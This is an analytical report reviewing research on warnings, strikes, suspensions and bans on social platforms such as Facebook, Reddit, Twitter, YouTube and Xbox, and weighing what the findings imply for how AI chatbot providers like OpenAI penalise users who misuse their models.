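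The Social Media Governance Initiative (SMGI) at Yale Law School, directed by Katsaros, summarises some experimental evidence from Facebook in *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*. Researchers randomly chose some users whose posts Facebook had removed and taught them about the platform's rules over the following week. These users then broke the rules slightly less often than the others and filed fewer appeals.

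SMGI presents this as support for procedural justice, but the users may simply have learned the rules. Many rule-breakers seem not to know them. In the Twitter survey, a quarter of respondents either thought Twitter had no rules about behaviour or were unsure, even though it had just enforced one against them. About a third said they had thought their post was appropriate. The experiment is a good reason to explain penalties, but it cannot separate the effect of feeling fairly treated from that of knowing what is forbidden.

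Evidence from Reddit has the same ambiguity. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) examined a sample of 32 million posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal had fewer posts removed later. They estimated that explaining every removal could reduce the likelihood of further removals by 20%. Explanations from bots were associated with as few later removals as explanations from people, which is somewhat easier to understand if explanations worked by teaching the rules than if they worked by treating users with respect. Moderators also choose when to explain, and may do so more often for users who seem worth keeping.

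Explanations may also make users less likely to leave. In another Reddit study, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues found that users who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. The right wording may depend on the offence, though. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), an observational study of 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit, found that the link between a message's style and users' later resistance varied with the reason for the removal.

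It is less clear that a failed appeal makes people feel fairly treated. SMGI advises platforms to let users explain themselves in writing because having a say is valuable even when it doesn't change the outcome. But Atreja and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants tried different appeal procedures, always lost, and considered none fairer than the others. The cases were hypothetical, so people with a real account at stake might have reacted differently.

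Even if fairness reduces reoffending on Wikipedia, the effect may be weaker among chatbot users. Katsaros and colleagues explain that fair treatment matters to people partly because it shows them they belong to a group, and that people dealing with outsiders care more about the outcome. Wikipedia's editors answer to colleagues they helped to elect, in front of other editors they will meet again, whereas a chatbot user answers to a company in private. A Wikipedia administrator can also check an apology against years of public comments, and other editors will notice if the person misbehaves again. Fraudsters would soon learn to apologise if an AI company routinely shortened suspensions for users who did.

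## Facebook, Twitter and other platforms: warnings and strikes

Many platforms start with steps milder than suspension, such as deleting the post, telling the user why, and perhaps recording a strike. The Roblox and Wikipedia studies cannot show whether such a notice has any effect, because everyone in them received a heavier penalty. Better evidence comes from Facebook, where software determined who got a warning, and from Twitter, where researchers sent the warnings themselves.

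### How the Facebook comparison works

A Facebook classifier gives each comment a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rule against violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above a certain threshold, and other users see them only if they choose to display all comments. If a comment scores above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deletes it and warns its author. If the author has one other recent violation, Facebook also blocks them from posting for 24 hours.

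Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used Facebook's deletion threshold as a substitute for a randomised trial, a method called regression discontinuity design. Their data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million adult users in the United States over three months in 2022. People whose comments score far above the threshold probably differ from people whose comments score far below it, so the study compared people whose comments scored just above or just below. Those comments are practically the same, and users don't know the scores, so they cannot adjust their wording to stay below the threshold. If users just above the threshold go on to break fewer rules than those just below, the likely reason is Facebook's action against them.

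The threshold did not decide every case, because Facebook deleted some comments below it after users reported them, and other systems left up some comments above it. The researchers therefore divided the change in later violations at the threshold by the change in the probability of deletion. For example, if the chance of deletion jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold, crossing it changes the outcome for only half of the users. If later violations drop by 0.05 per user, deletion prevents 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, violations per affected user.

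Two checks support the method. Scores did not cluster just below the threshold, as they would if users were writing comments to stay under it, and users on either side had behaved alike beforehand. Both groups had also just posted the same kind of comment, so regression to the mean should affect them equally. However, Facebook was already hiding comments just below the threshold, so the study compares deletion with hiding and cannot show how deletion compares with doing nothing.

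### First-time and repeat offenders

Among users with no recent violations, deleting a comment and warning the user reduced the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next seven days by 0.117 per user. This was roughly half the average for users just below the threshold, who had about 0.23 such comments each. Longer suspensions on Roblox had a far smaller effect, but Roblox compared two penalties, whereas many Facebook users just below the threshold may not have noticed that anything had happened.

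Warned users wrote an average of 4.6 fewer posts and comments that week than users just below the threshold, who averaged 13. Over four weeks, the difference in posting was about two and not statistically significant, but warned users still averaged 0.192 fewer violations. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the warning discouraged rule-breaking for longer than it discouraged commenting.

They call the effect long-lasting, which may overstate it. The cumulative reduction was 0.117 after one week, 0.144 after two, 0.196 after three and 0.192 after four, so most of the effect appeared in the first week and the fourth week added nothing. The later figures cover fewer users and are less precise, but they are compatible with users returning to their old violation rate within a month. Users did not, however, commit extra violations later to make up for those they had skipped.

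For repeat offenders, the researchers left the 24-hour suspension out of the follow-up period so that the lockout could not lower the count. These users had 0.107 fewer violations in the first seven days and 0.277 fewer in 28 days. The 21-day result was not statistically significant. The reductions look similar to those for first-time offenders, but the true 28-day reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.48. Repeat offenders received the suspension together with the deletion and the warning, so the study cannot show how much the suspension contributed.

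Deletion also affected other participants in the thread. In threads with no more than 20 comments at the time of deletion, they had about 0.9 fewer comments hidden or deleted afterwards. This effect cannot occur in a private conversation with a chatbot, which has no other participants.

All these results concern borderline comments and may not hold for blatant threats. Like any reoffence rate, they also miss violations that escape detection.

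### Does it matter that the user is told?

Hiding a Facebook comment had no detectable effect on its author's behavior. Among first-time offenders, the estimated change over seven days was close to zero in a sample of more than 700,000. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) suggest this is because Facebook tells people when it deletes a comment but not when it hides one.

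This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it. They ran two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. A filter removed 12% of views of offensive comments in the first trial and 95% of views of offensive posts in the second. Users who saw the filtered version wrote about as much offensive material as those who didn't. But Nextdoor did not randomise whose posts it hid, so the trials provide little evidence about how people react when their own posts disappear, especially as very few of the users wrote anything offensive.

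The Facebook study is better evidence on this point, though deleting a comment differs from hiding it in other ways besides notifying the user. Deletion removes the comment's whole audience, and the warning implies that worse may follow. An AI company that blocks an answer without telling the user it has recorded a violation should probably expect little change in behaviour. It may still prefer not to notify a professional fraudster, because a notice would show them what the detector can catch.

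### Warnings from strangers on Twitter

*Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a warning from someone with no power to punish could reduce hateful language. In July 2020 the researchers identified 5,754 recently created Twitter accounts that had used words from a list of hateful terms, and waited for Twitter to suspend some of them. Twitter suspended 59 within two weeks. The researchers then selected 4,327 followers of 27 suspended users. Each follower had used hateful terms in at least 3% of their tweets over the previous month.

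The researchers randomly assigned each follower one of six warnings or none. They posted the warnings as public tweets from accounts they had created, each with about 100 followers. Each warning said that someone the recipient followed had lost their account, apparently for hateful language, and that the same could happen to the recipient. Some versions stressed what the recipient would lose if suspended, while others were meant to make the warning more credible or legitimate. One polite version, quoted by the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics (2021), acknowledged the recipient's right to self-expression before adding that "using hate speech can get you suspended".

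In the following week, the hateful share of the recipients' tweets fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%, a relative reduction of 10%. Someone who tweeted eight times a day, the average in the sample, would have posted about 0.4 fewer hateful tweets that week. Over a month, the researchers found no effect.

The most polite warnings seemed to work best, with reductions of 15 to 20%, but the differences between versions were small enough to be due to chance. The two warnings that stressed what users would lose if suspended did worst, and neither had a statistically significant effect. This fits Nagin's conclusion that severity deters little, but it also fits another explanation that Yildirim and colleagues raise, that the warnings may have made people think about their language without frightening them. In another randomised trial on Twitter, which Grüning and Katsaros cite,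 a prompt that contained no threat and asked users to reconsider an offensive reply before sending it also reduced later offensive tweets.

A warning from Twitter itself might have worked better, because Twitter could carry out the threat. It might also have caused resentment. None of the six warnings made people more hateful, but the researchers caution that a message from a large company could provoke a different reaction.

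### Why Meta gave up early 30-day blocks

In February 2023 Meta made Facebook's penalties for minor violations milder. Under the old system, users could quickly receive a 30-day block on posting. Bickert, Meta's vice president of content policy, explained in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* that the company would now delete the post and explain why, but would typically not restrict the account until the seventh violation. Restrictions on posting in groups could come sooner. Serious violations, such as posts involving terrorism or child exploitation, would still have immediate consequences. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had pressed for more proportionate penalties.

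Meta's first reason was that long blocks frustrated well-meaning people and did little to teach them the rules. Bickert gives the example of someone who jokes "I'm on my way to kidnap you" before taking a friend out to dinner. A short explanation would teach this person at least as much as a month's block. The joke could violate the rule on violence and incitement that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied, so some of the first-time offenders in their data may also have been joking.

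The second reason was that blocks made it harder for Meta to spot patterns of violations, and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer. Blocked users cannot post, so they add no violations to their record. Suppose a platform closes an account at the tenth violation, and a user breaks a rule every three days when able to post. The account lasts about a month without blocks, but about eight months if every violation from the third onwards brings a 30-day block.

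In this example the user commits ten violations either way, so the blocks only spread the harm over a longer period. But if each strike expired after 90 days, the blocked user would never have more than a few at once and would never lose the account. A company that combines long suspensions with quick strike expiry may therefore let its most persistent offenders keep their accounts.

If a platform leaves an account open so that its record can grow, the user goes on breaking the rules. That may be acceptable when the violations are rude comments, but it would be reckless when a chatbot user is asking about weapons. Meta's exception for serious violations reflects this, and research on Reddit supports the exception. *Who, Why, and How* found that moderating the most serious violations could make people participate less but did not bring them to follow the rules. Warnings and similar measures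 are meant for rule-breakers who act in good faith or can reform, and Grüning and Kamin (2025) point out in their review *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* that researchers who design these measures assume such people exist.

Bickert's main evidence for the reform is that nearly 80% of users with few strikes do not break the rules again within 60 days. She takes this to mean that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. But she does not compare how often users reoffended under the old and new systems, and the Roblox trials suggest that heavier penalties reduce reoffending a little. Meta may still have been right to accept slightly more reoffending in return for fewer harsh penalties on people who had made a joke.

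### Strike rules on TikTok, YouTube and Xbox

TikTok changed its rules in the same month but made them stricter for repeat offenders. It had relied on temporary bans from posting or commenting. The new rules permanently ban an account that collects too many strikes for one feature, such as comments, or under one policy, such as bullying. There is also a limit on total strikes. Strikes expire after 90 days, and severe violations lead to an immediate ban. TikTok later added a first warning that does not count as a strike, according to Communicate Online's *TikTok Introduces New Measures for Safer Content Creation and Sharing*.

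In *Supporting creators with an updated account enforcement system*, De Bailliencourt (2023) justified the change with TikTok's own analysis. Almost 90% of repeat violators consistently used the same feature to break the rules, and over 75% repeatedly broke the same policy.

These figures are less striking if most people on TikTok mainly use one feature anyway. Someone who comments every day but never makes videos can only reoffend in the comments. The figures could also support a milder penalty than the one TikTok chose. If nearly all repeat violators misuse a single feature, TikTok could remove only that feature, as Roblox now does with chat. It is unclear whether they would then misuse another feature, since the figures come from people who could still use the one they preferred.

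YouTube first issues a warning. The first strike after that blocks uploads for one week, a second within 90 days blocks them for two weeks, and a third can get the channel removed. YouTube introduced these steps in 2019 (*Making our strikes system clear and consistent*). Since August 2023, creators have been able to clear a warning by taking a short course and not breaking the same policy for 90 days (*An update to Community Guidelines warnings*).

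Microsoft's gaming service Xbox gives players more strikes for worse behaviour, much like penalty points on a driving licence. Under the system as Xbox (2023) described it at launch, players lose access to social features such as messaging and multiplayer games for one day at two strikes, seven days at four, and a year at eight. Suspended players can still play alone. Strikes expire after six months, so anyone who returns from the one-year suspension starts with a clean record.

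### What the companies' figures cannot show

Meta, YouTube and Xbox have all published figures suggesting that most sanctioned users do not offend again. Xbox's second announcement (Xbox, 2024) came nine months after its strike system began.

| Company | Users counted | Share not caught again | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2019 | Creators with a first strike | 94% | "Never" |
| YouTube, 2023 | Creators who received a warning | More than 80% | "Never" |
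| Meta, 2023 | Users with few strikes | Nearly 80% | 60 days |
| Xbox, 2023 | Players suspended in 2022 | About two thirds | Not stated |
| Xbox, 2024 | Players with a strike | 88% | Up to nine months |
| Xbox, 2024 | Players with a strike after a voice-chat report | 98% | Not stated |

YouTube presented its 94% figure as proof that the strikes system "works". Xbox had also shortened 44% of the suspensions that would previously have lasted three days or more, and concluded from its figures that most players improve after one suspension, even a short one. Neither company said how many similar users would have stopped without the penalty, which it would need to know to draw such a conclusion.

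The share of users who do not reoffend can be high even after a light sanction or none. On Roblox, nearly as many users avoided further violations after an hour's suspension as after a day's. On Facebook, first-time offenders just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 further violations in a week, so at least 77% of them had none, although Facebook had generally not warned them. A company that looked only at those users could conclude that a minimal response is very effective.

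YouTube's figures don't establish whether giving a warning instead of a first strike increased reoffending. Before 2019, a first violation brought a strike, and 6% of creators with a first strike got a second. Later, a first violation brought only a warning, and up to 20% of warned creators broke the rules again. The 6% counts only second strikes, while the 20% counts any further violation. YouTube's rules and its ability to detect violations may also have changed, and neither figure includes violations that happened after the count.

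The apparent improvement on Xbox has similar problems. A third of the players suspended in 2022 were suspended again, while only 12% of those with a strike under the new system received another penalty. But many in the second group had had a few months at most in which to reoffend, and the two groups may have committed different violations. The 98% figure for voice chat also depends on player reports, because repeat abuse earns no second strike unless a player reports it. Xbox's later summary of its transparency report (Xbox, 2026) highlights a 90% drop in complaints about spam messages but gives no new reoffence rate.

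Companies could evaluate their warnings better without running an experiment. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using their method to evaluate other moderation systems, and it may suit AI services whose classifiers also produce scores. If a chatbot provider sends warnings when a score exceeds a threshold, it can compare the later behaviour of users just above and just below that threshold. Human review before each warning would not invalidate the comparison as long as the chance of a warning still jumps at the threshold. But the provider would need to monitor both groups equally closely afterwards.

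### YouTube's route back after a termination

YouTube used to ban creators for life when it terminated their channels, unless they won an appeal. In October 2025, as PPC Land reported, it began a pilot that lets some of these creators apply for a new channel after one year. YouTube considers how severe or persistent the violations were, and whether the creator's behaviour on or off the site could still harm others. The pilot excludes people who lost their channels for copyright infringement or for breaking YouTube's Creator Responsibility policies.

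Successful applicants start without their old subscribers, though they can upload old videos that comply with the rules. Rejected applicants get no further chance, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Explains Why Only Some Banned Creators Will Be Welcomed Back*. In August 2026, YouTube's help page still described the scheme as a gradual pilot.

YouTube is also testing a way for channels to avoid termination for spam. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations*, reports that eligible channels enter a 30-day locked period, during which they cannot upload or comment. The owner can appeal, or can edit or delete the offending videos and ask for a review. If that fails, the owner can still save the channel by deleting every video. YouTube terminates the channel if the owner does nothing.

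This requires more than an apology, because YouTube can check whether the videos are gone. A creator with years of work on a channel may have good reason to comply. A spammer who can easily produce new videos loses little by deleting the old ones, and keeps an established channel they would otherwise have to replace.

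## Reddit and Twitter: what permanent bans achieve and where banned users go

A permanent ban can improve a platform without changing the people it removes. If someone who posts racist abuse on Reddit moves to another website and continues there, Reddit has less abuse but the internet may have just as much. Researchers disagree about whether social media bans work, according to *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*. This is partly because some studies measure what happens on the platform and others measure what happens to the people who leave it.

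Most of the evidence from Reddit concerns the closing of whole user-run forums, called subreddits. When the company closes one, its members keep their accounts. That is milder than losing an account, but it lets researchers see what members do afterwards on the rest of the site.

### Two hateful forums closed in 2015

In June 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, where members ridiculed pictures of overweight people, and in August it closed r/CoonTown, a forum for racist abuse of Black Americans. In *You Can’t Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed everyone who had posted in either forum at least five times that year. They matched each member with a user from other forums that members visited, based on account age, number of posts and votes received.

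To measure hate speech, the researchers used software to pick out 100 words characteristic of each forum. They then checked the words by hand and kept those that people mostly used hatefully, 18 for the first forum and 23 for the second.

| | r/fatpeoplehate | r/CoonTown |
|---|---|---|
| Members followed | 22,211 | 3,347 |
| Stopped posting on Reddit (matched users) | 21.2% (10.5%) | 19.3% (15.7%) |
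| Deleted their account (matched users) | 12.0% (11.2%) | 21.3% (13.4%) |
| Fall in hate words relative to matched users, hand-checked list | 91% | 81% |
| The same, full automatic list | 82% | 59% |

The closures seem to have made some members leave, though far fewer than the raw figures suggest, because many of the matched users stopped posting too. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also warn that an account can become inactive while its owner keeps posting under another name.

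People often cite the study's finding that the remaining members used at least 80% less hate speech, which holds for the hand-checked words but not for the longer list. The "before" figure covers everything members wrote on Reddit, including their posts in the two forums, where most of the hate speech was. Closing the forums removed those posts automatically, so the 80% does not mean that members became much more polite in the other forums where they were already posting.

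Members of the closed forums did not take the hate speech with them to other forums. The researchers found no significant change in hate speech, from either the newcomers or the existing users, in forums where these members at least doubled their posting after the closures. Reddit had helped by closing copycat forums within weeks. Moderators elsewhere may also have become stricter for fear that their own forums would be closed next.

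### The removal of 2,000 forums in 2020

In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 forums for promoting hate, including r/The_Donald, a large forum for Donald Trump supporters. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed 16,540 regular members of the 15 most popular closed forums for seven months before and after the closures. It counted only comments made outside those forums, so the result excludes the automatic reduction that inflated the 2015 figure.

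The change was much smaller. After the closures, 15.6% of the members never commented on Reddit again during the study. Among those who stayed, toxicity fell by 6.6% on average. (Toxicity here is a score from 0 to 1 that software gives a comment for how rude or hostile it is.)

That study had no comparison group. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) added one of about 17,000 users from three big general forums, and the estimated fall in toxicity shrank to 4.1%. Only about 2% of the comparison users stopped commenting, so the closures probably caused most of the departures. The former members also wrote 32% fewer comments outside the closed forums than before, but the comparison group wrote 28% fewer, so the closures probably explain little of that drop.

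In 14 of the 15 forums, the people who left Reddit had been more toxic than those who stayed. Their departure partly explains why Reddit became a little more civil, but it is not evidence of how they behaved afterwards.

About 5% of the members who stayed became much more toxic, and the researchers call them resentful. Their toxicity scores rose by more than 0.1, which is over 70% of the typical score before the closures. Some of them would probably have changed as much without the closures, because the average score of someone who writes few comments can swing widely. But scores also spread out more among former members than in the comparison group, so the closures may well have provoked some people. Cima and colleagues found that most of the resentful users did not become more active or attract more attention, which limited the damage.

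Habib, Bin Musa and colleagues (2019) reported less favourable results in *To Act or React?*, an earlier study of 38 forums that Reddit had either banned or hidden from its search results. Members' comments were offensive about as often after Reddit acted as before, and members of the banned forums remained very active in other hateful forums that Reddit had left open. This suggests that the 2015 closures succeeded partly because Reddit also closed the obvious substitutes.

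### Members who moved to other sites

Some communities set up their own websites when Reddit acted against them. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two of these, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who blamed their looks for their lack of a partner. The study compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it.

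Daily posts dropped by 55% for The_Donald and 73% for Incels, and fewer new people joined. Posting on The_Donald's new site later rose, possibly because of the protests over the killing of George Floyd. The researchers matched 8,651 users of that site to Reddit accounts with the same name. These users typically posted a little over half as much there as they had on Reddit.

The most active quarter of these users cut their posting by about three quarters, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues take as a sign that the move had not energised a dedicated core. But the least active quarter doubled their posting, and regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, so the drop is weaker evidence than it seems.

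The_Donald's users became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats and "leftists", the toxic share rose by 42% right after the move. Incels showed no significant change. But even if the same increase had applied to every post on The_Donald's site, the drop in posting would have left about a third fewer toxic posts in total. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm being considered. Fewer people read and wrote abuse, but a smaller and angrier group might be more likely to produce someone violent, a risk that counting posts cannot measure.

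*Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (Russo, Verginer and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,478 members of three closed forums who used both Reddit and the forums' new sites with similar members who seemed to have stayed only on Reddit. After r/The_Donald closed, toxicity on Reddit rose by 68% among members who also used its new site, 23% more than among the matched members. The extra rise was 41% for r/GenderCritical, a forum hostile to trans women, and 20% for r/Incels. But for r/Incels, the researchers found no evidence that the gap in toxicity kept widening from week to week.

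People chose whether to join the new sites, and those who were angriest about the closures may have been the most likely to join. Matching users on their earlier behaviour cannot rule this out. The timing does give some evidence that the new sites influenced the people who joined, because the gap began to grow faster about eight weeks after the closures, around when most of them first posted there. Russo and colleagues also found that toxicity rose among the matched users, whereas Cima and colleagues found that it fell slightly among members in general. Russo's matched users resembled those who moved, so they may not have been typical members.

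The_Donald and Incels had to build new sites and persuade people to follow. Users of Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, had ready-made alternatives when it went offline for six weeks after the Capitol riot of January 2021. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used browsing data from 112,705 people and found that similar sites such as Gab and Rumble gained from Parler's absence, and that activity on fringe social media overall rose.

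### Islamic State supporters on Twitter

Twitter's campaign against the Islamic State provides better evidence on losing an account. In *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, Berger and Perez (2016) monitored English-speaking supporters from June to October 2015, using a list that one supporter kept to help others find each other. In the last month of close monitoring, Twitter suspended about 1.8% of the listed accounts a day. At that rate, half the accounts on a list would disappear in roughly 38 days.

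The supporters had little trouble getting new accounts. They took over abandoned ones by resetting the passwords, and one claimed to have 52,000 to give away. Rebuilding a following was much harder. Berger and Perez examined the four users who had been suspended and returned most often, and found that each lost followers and tweeted less over the period. Two of them stayed online for several days after returning but didn't come close to their earlier numbers.

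The sample was only four people, and without a comparison group it is unclear how much of the decline the suspensions caused. Some supporters may have tweeted less to avoid attention. But supporters also saw rebuilding a network as the hard part of returning. A guide attributed to the keeper of the list told suspended users to concentrate on that, because opening an account was easy.

Supporters also knew that moving elsewhere would cut them off from the wider public. One wrote on the messaging service Telegram that hardly anyone from the "general public" would follow a channel there, only people who already agreed and enemies who wanted to report it. Supporters launched a web forum in December 2015. It had 95 members before its public announcement and gained seven in the three weeks after it.

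Twitter had to keep suspending accounts for the losses to add up. Conway and Lakhani reported in *Islamic State's Twitter network is decimated* that by 2017 Twitter was quickly suspending most Islamic State accounts, but not those of other extremists. By then, the group's supporters were less active on Twitter and many had moved to encrypted messaging, according to GW Today's *Islamic State Supporters Shift From Twitter to Encrypted Messaging* (2017). They reached fewer strangers there, but outsiders could see less of what they were planning.

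### What happens to the audience

A ban also affects people who keep their accounts. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six occasions on which Facebook removed known members of hate organisations, and tracked the organisations' audiences. After the removals, audience members on average saw and produced less hateful content, and engaged less with others in the network.

This study is probably the best evidence that removing a few accounts can change the behaviour of many other people. It covers several organisations, and Facebook could observe what people saw as well as what they wrote. But both researchers worked for Meta, which had an interest in the result, and some of the audience may have followed the banned members to another site despite the fall on Facebook.

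*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) measures attention outside the platforms that imposed the bans. A year after influencers lost their accounts, attention to them was an estimated 63% lower on Google and 43% lower on Wikipedia than it would otherwise have been. The margins of error are wide, at 46 to 75% for Google and 24 to 57% for Wikipedia. Temporary bans also reduced attention, which suggests that influencers can find it hard to recover a following even after they get their accounts back.

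Much of the effect of a social media ban therefore seems to come from the loss of an audience. Islamic State supporters could replace an account in minutes, but not its followers. The_Donald's new site attracted fewer newcomers, and banned influencers became less prominent even though they could still publish elsewhere. Parler's users lost much less, perhaps because most of them wanted somewhere to read and talk, and Gab already offered that.

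### What a banned chatbot user loses

A banned chatbot user has no followers to lose, and the model answers a new account as well as it answered the old one, so a user who gets back in recovers nearly everything at once. The user still loses the account's history and any trust earned with it. A careful misuser can keep copies of the history, which may include saved conversations, uploaded files and whatever the chatbot had stored about the user's work. Earned trust, such as a higher usage limit or access to a restricted model, is harder to replace if new accounts start with less.

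For this reason, the Twitter results probably overstate what a ban would do to a chatbot user who is determined to return. Four or five suspensions wore down the Islamic State supporters because they lost followers each time. A fraudster has no followers to lose on a chatbot, so losing a fifth account leaves them no worse off than losing the first, apart from the cost of getting another.

Some chatbot misusers have an audience on another service. A propagandist, for example, may use a chatbot to write posts and then publish them on Facebook. If the AI company bans the propagandist, they lose a writing tool but keep their readers unless Facebook also bans them. The AI company might therefore do more good by telling Facebook which accounts are publishing the posts than by closing the propagandist's chatbot account. Similarly, someone who sells a fraud tool built on a commercial model can keep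 their customers after the provider cuts off access by connecting the tool to a different model.

Reddit's former members also had to deal with moderators and other users wherever they went. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that this may have kept hate speech from spreading to other forums. A banned chatbot user who switches to another chatbot faces no moderators or other users there, so only the new provider's safeguards could play that role.

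### Other providers and downloadable models

Banned chatbot users can move to another service more easily than The_Donald's members could, because they do not need anyone else to move with them. They can sign up with another AI company the same day. In this respect they are more like Parler's users, who had several existing platforms to choose from. Unless AI companies share information about the people they ban, the new provider will treat the misuser as a first-time customer.

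Account bans cannot keep people from using downloadable models, also called open-weight models. Developers publish the model files, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Developers cannot see how people use the copies or take them back, and users can retrain a model to refuse less. The largest models need expensive computers, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can close accounts. But a misuser can switch hosts or run a smaller model at home.

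The main drawback of switching to a downloadable model is that it may be less capable. Sebastian Raschka estimated the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. By his calculation, the best downloadable model on 3 December, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap could be longer or shorter for a particular kind of misuse.

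A banned user loses little or no time if another good provider of closed models still accepts them. If they were shut out of all the leading closed models, they would stay about three months behind for as long as the gap lasted, because those models would keep improving too.

For many misusers, being three months behind the newest models makes no difference. Much older models could write convincing fake bank messages, abuse, or enough fake reviews to flood a website. A ban may still inconvenience these misusers, and a few may give up.

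The delay matters most to attackers who are competing with defenders. If a new closed model can find security flaws that earlier models missed, software companies can use it to repair their own products, and attackers who have to wait three months will find fewer flaws left. This works only if the companies repair the flaws in that time and their customers install the repairs. It also doesn't stop attackers who use the closed model through someone else's account.

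The delay may also help against someone seeking advice on a dangerous weapon, if the missing step is available only from the newest closed models. Three months could be enough to warn the authorities or prepare a defence. But a patient person can wait for a downloadable model to catch up, and after that no provider can withdraw the advice. The delay protects more against someone who has a deadline or is likely to lose interest.

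Displacement can also leave the authorities with less information. A provider that closes a dangerous user's account stops seeing that person's requests, and if the person switches to a model on their own computer, no other company will see their requests either. If the requests suggest a real plan to hurt someone, the provider should consider contacting the police when it imposes the ban, because it may not get another warning.

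## How OpenAI and Anthropic escalate penalties

AI companies warn, suspend and ban users much as social platforms do. They can also step in while someone is using the model, for example by holding back an answer for an extra check or passing the request to a weaker model. OpenAI describes these measures in some detail and has different rules for ChatGPT users and for developers who build products on its models.

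### Penalties for ChatGPT users

In November 2026 OpenAI listed three steps for accounts that break its rules: a warning, a temporary suspension and permanent closure. A warning leaves the account working, but for some violations it sets a deadline, after which OpenAI may close the account if the problem continues. The suspension seems to be a recent addition to the published rules, because the July version of the guidance, *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, went straight from warnings to unspecified "further restrictions" and permanent deactivation.

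OpenAI announced one use for temporary suspensions on 30 October. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account after several such endings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The penalty grows with repetition, so a crime novelist whose conversation is ended once loses a few minutes' work, while someone who keeps returning to the same plan loses the account for a while. The user also notices when a conversation is ended, so the first step can serve as a warning.

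EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* reports that OpenAI may first warn a user who requests child sexual abuse material or suspend the account temporarily, and may remove it permanently after repeated violations. A warning seems very mild for such a grave offence, and Meta excludes child exploitation from its lenient first steps. But a request that the model refuses produces no material, and a warning may reach someone who would accept help. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published the same day, describes measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help.

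OpenAI can also ban an account without a prior warning. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company usually responds to a problematic prompt with a warning or a blocked answer, but it may ban an account for "egregious behavior" in a very limited set of circumstances. Its examples of reasons for closing an account include child abuse, help with violence, harassment and fraud. These offences differ so much in gravity that the list gives users little idea which would lead to an immediate ban.

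### Penalties for developers

Developers use OpenAI's models through its programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI's customer is then an organisation, and the person typing may be one of thousands of end users who have no account with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety checks* sets out separate measures for the organisation and for the end user:

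| Measure | What leads to it | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed answer while an extra check runs | A possible violation | Nobody, unless the check fails and the answer is withheld |
| Error and warning email | Repeated high-risk requests | Nobody yet |
| Loss of the model | High-risk requests that continue, usually for more than seven days | The whole organisation |
| Block on one end user | A violation that OpenAI is highly confident about | That end user |
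| Loss of all access | Repeated violations by the organisation | The whole organisation |

The organisation has seven days to stop the requests before it loses access to the model. OpenAI does not say how long the loss of access lasts.

During the week's grace, OpenAI returns errors to organisations that keep making high-risk requests, and if an extra check fails, it shows none of the answer. Without these filters, the grace period would be reckless. The week gives the developer time to find out which user is responsible, but it also gives a misuser more time to get answers if the filters miss some of the requests.

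OpenAI graduates its penalties for organisations, but it can block an end user after a single violation if it is confident about it. OpenAI says it cannot currently lift such a block. Miceli's model supports a heavy first penalty when the harm could be grave and few people would offend by mistake, which may be true of attempts to make a biological weapon. But it does not justify a block that the company cannot undo after a mistake.

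These rules currently apply to risky biological and chemical activity. They refer throughout to GPT-5, but the sample code beside them uses the newer GPT-6.1 Terra. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI applies every step the same way to its latest models.

OpenAI is more forgiving about suspected hacking. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers API models with high hacking ability, OpenAI may temporarily remove a customer's access to a model after too much suspicious activity, while it reviews that activity. The restriction lasts seven days, but the customer can ask support to end it sooner. If an organisation identifies its end users to OpenAI, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review.

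The difference makes some sense because security professionals look for the same flaws as attackers, and OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may flag their legitimate work. A week-long restriction harms these professionals less than a permanent block would, but it does less to stop an attacker, who can continue a week later or use another account in the meantime.

OpenAI has agreed not to retain some organisations' data. For these customers, it also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes after the model has begun to answer. This may be because OpenAI has less material to review afterwards.

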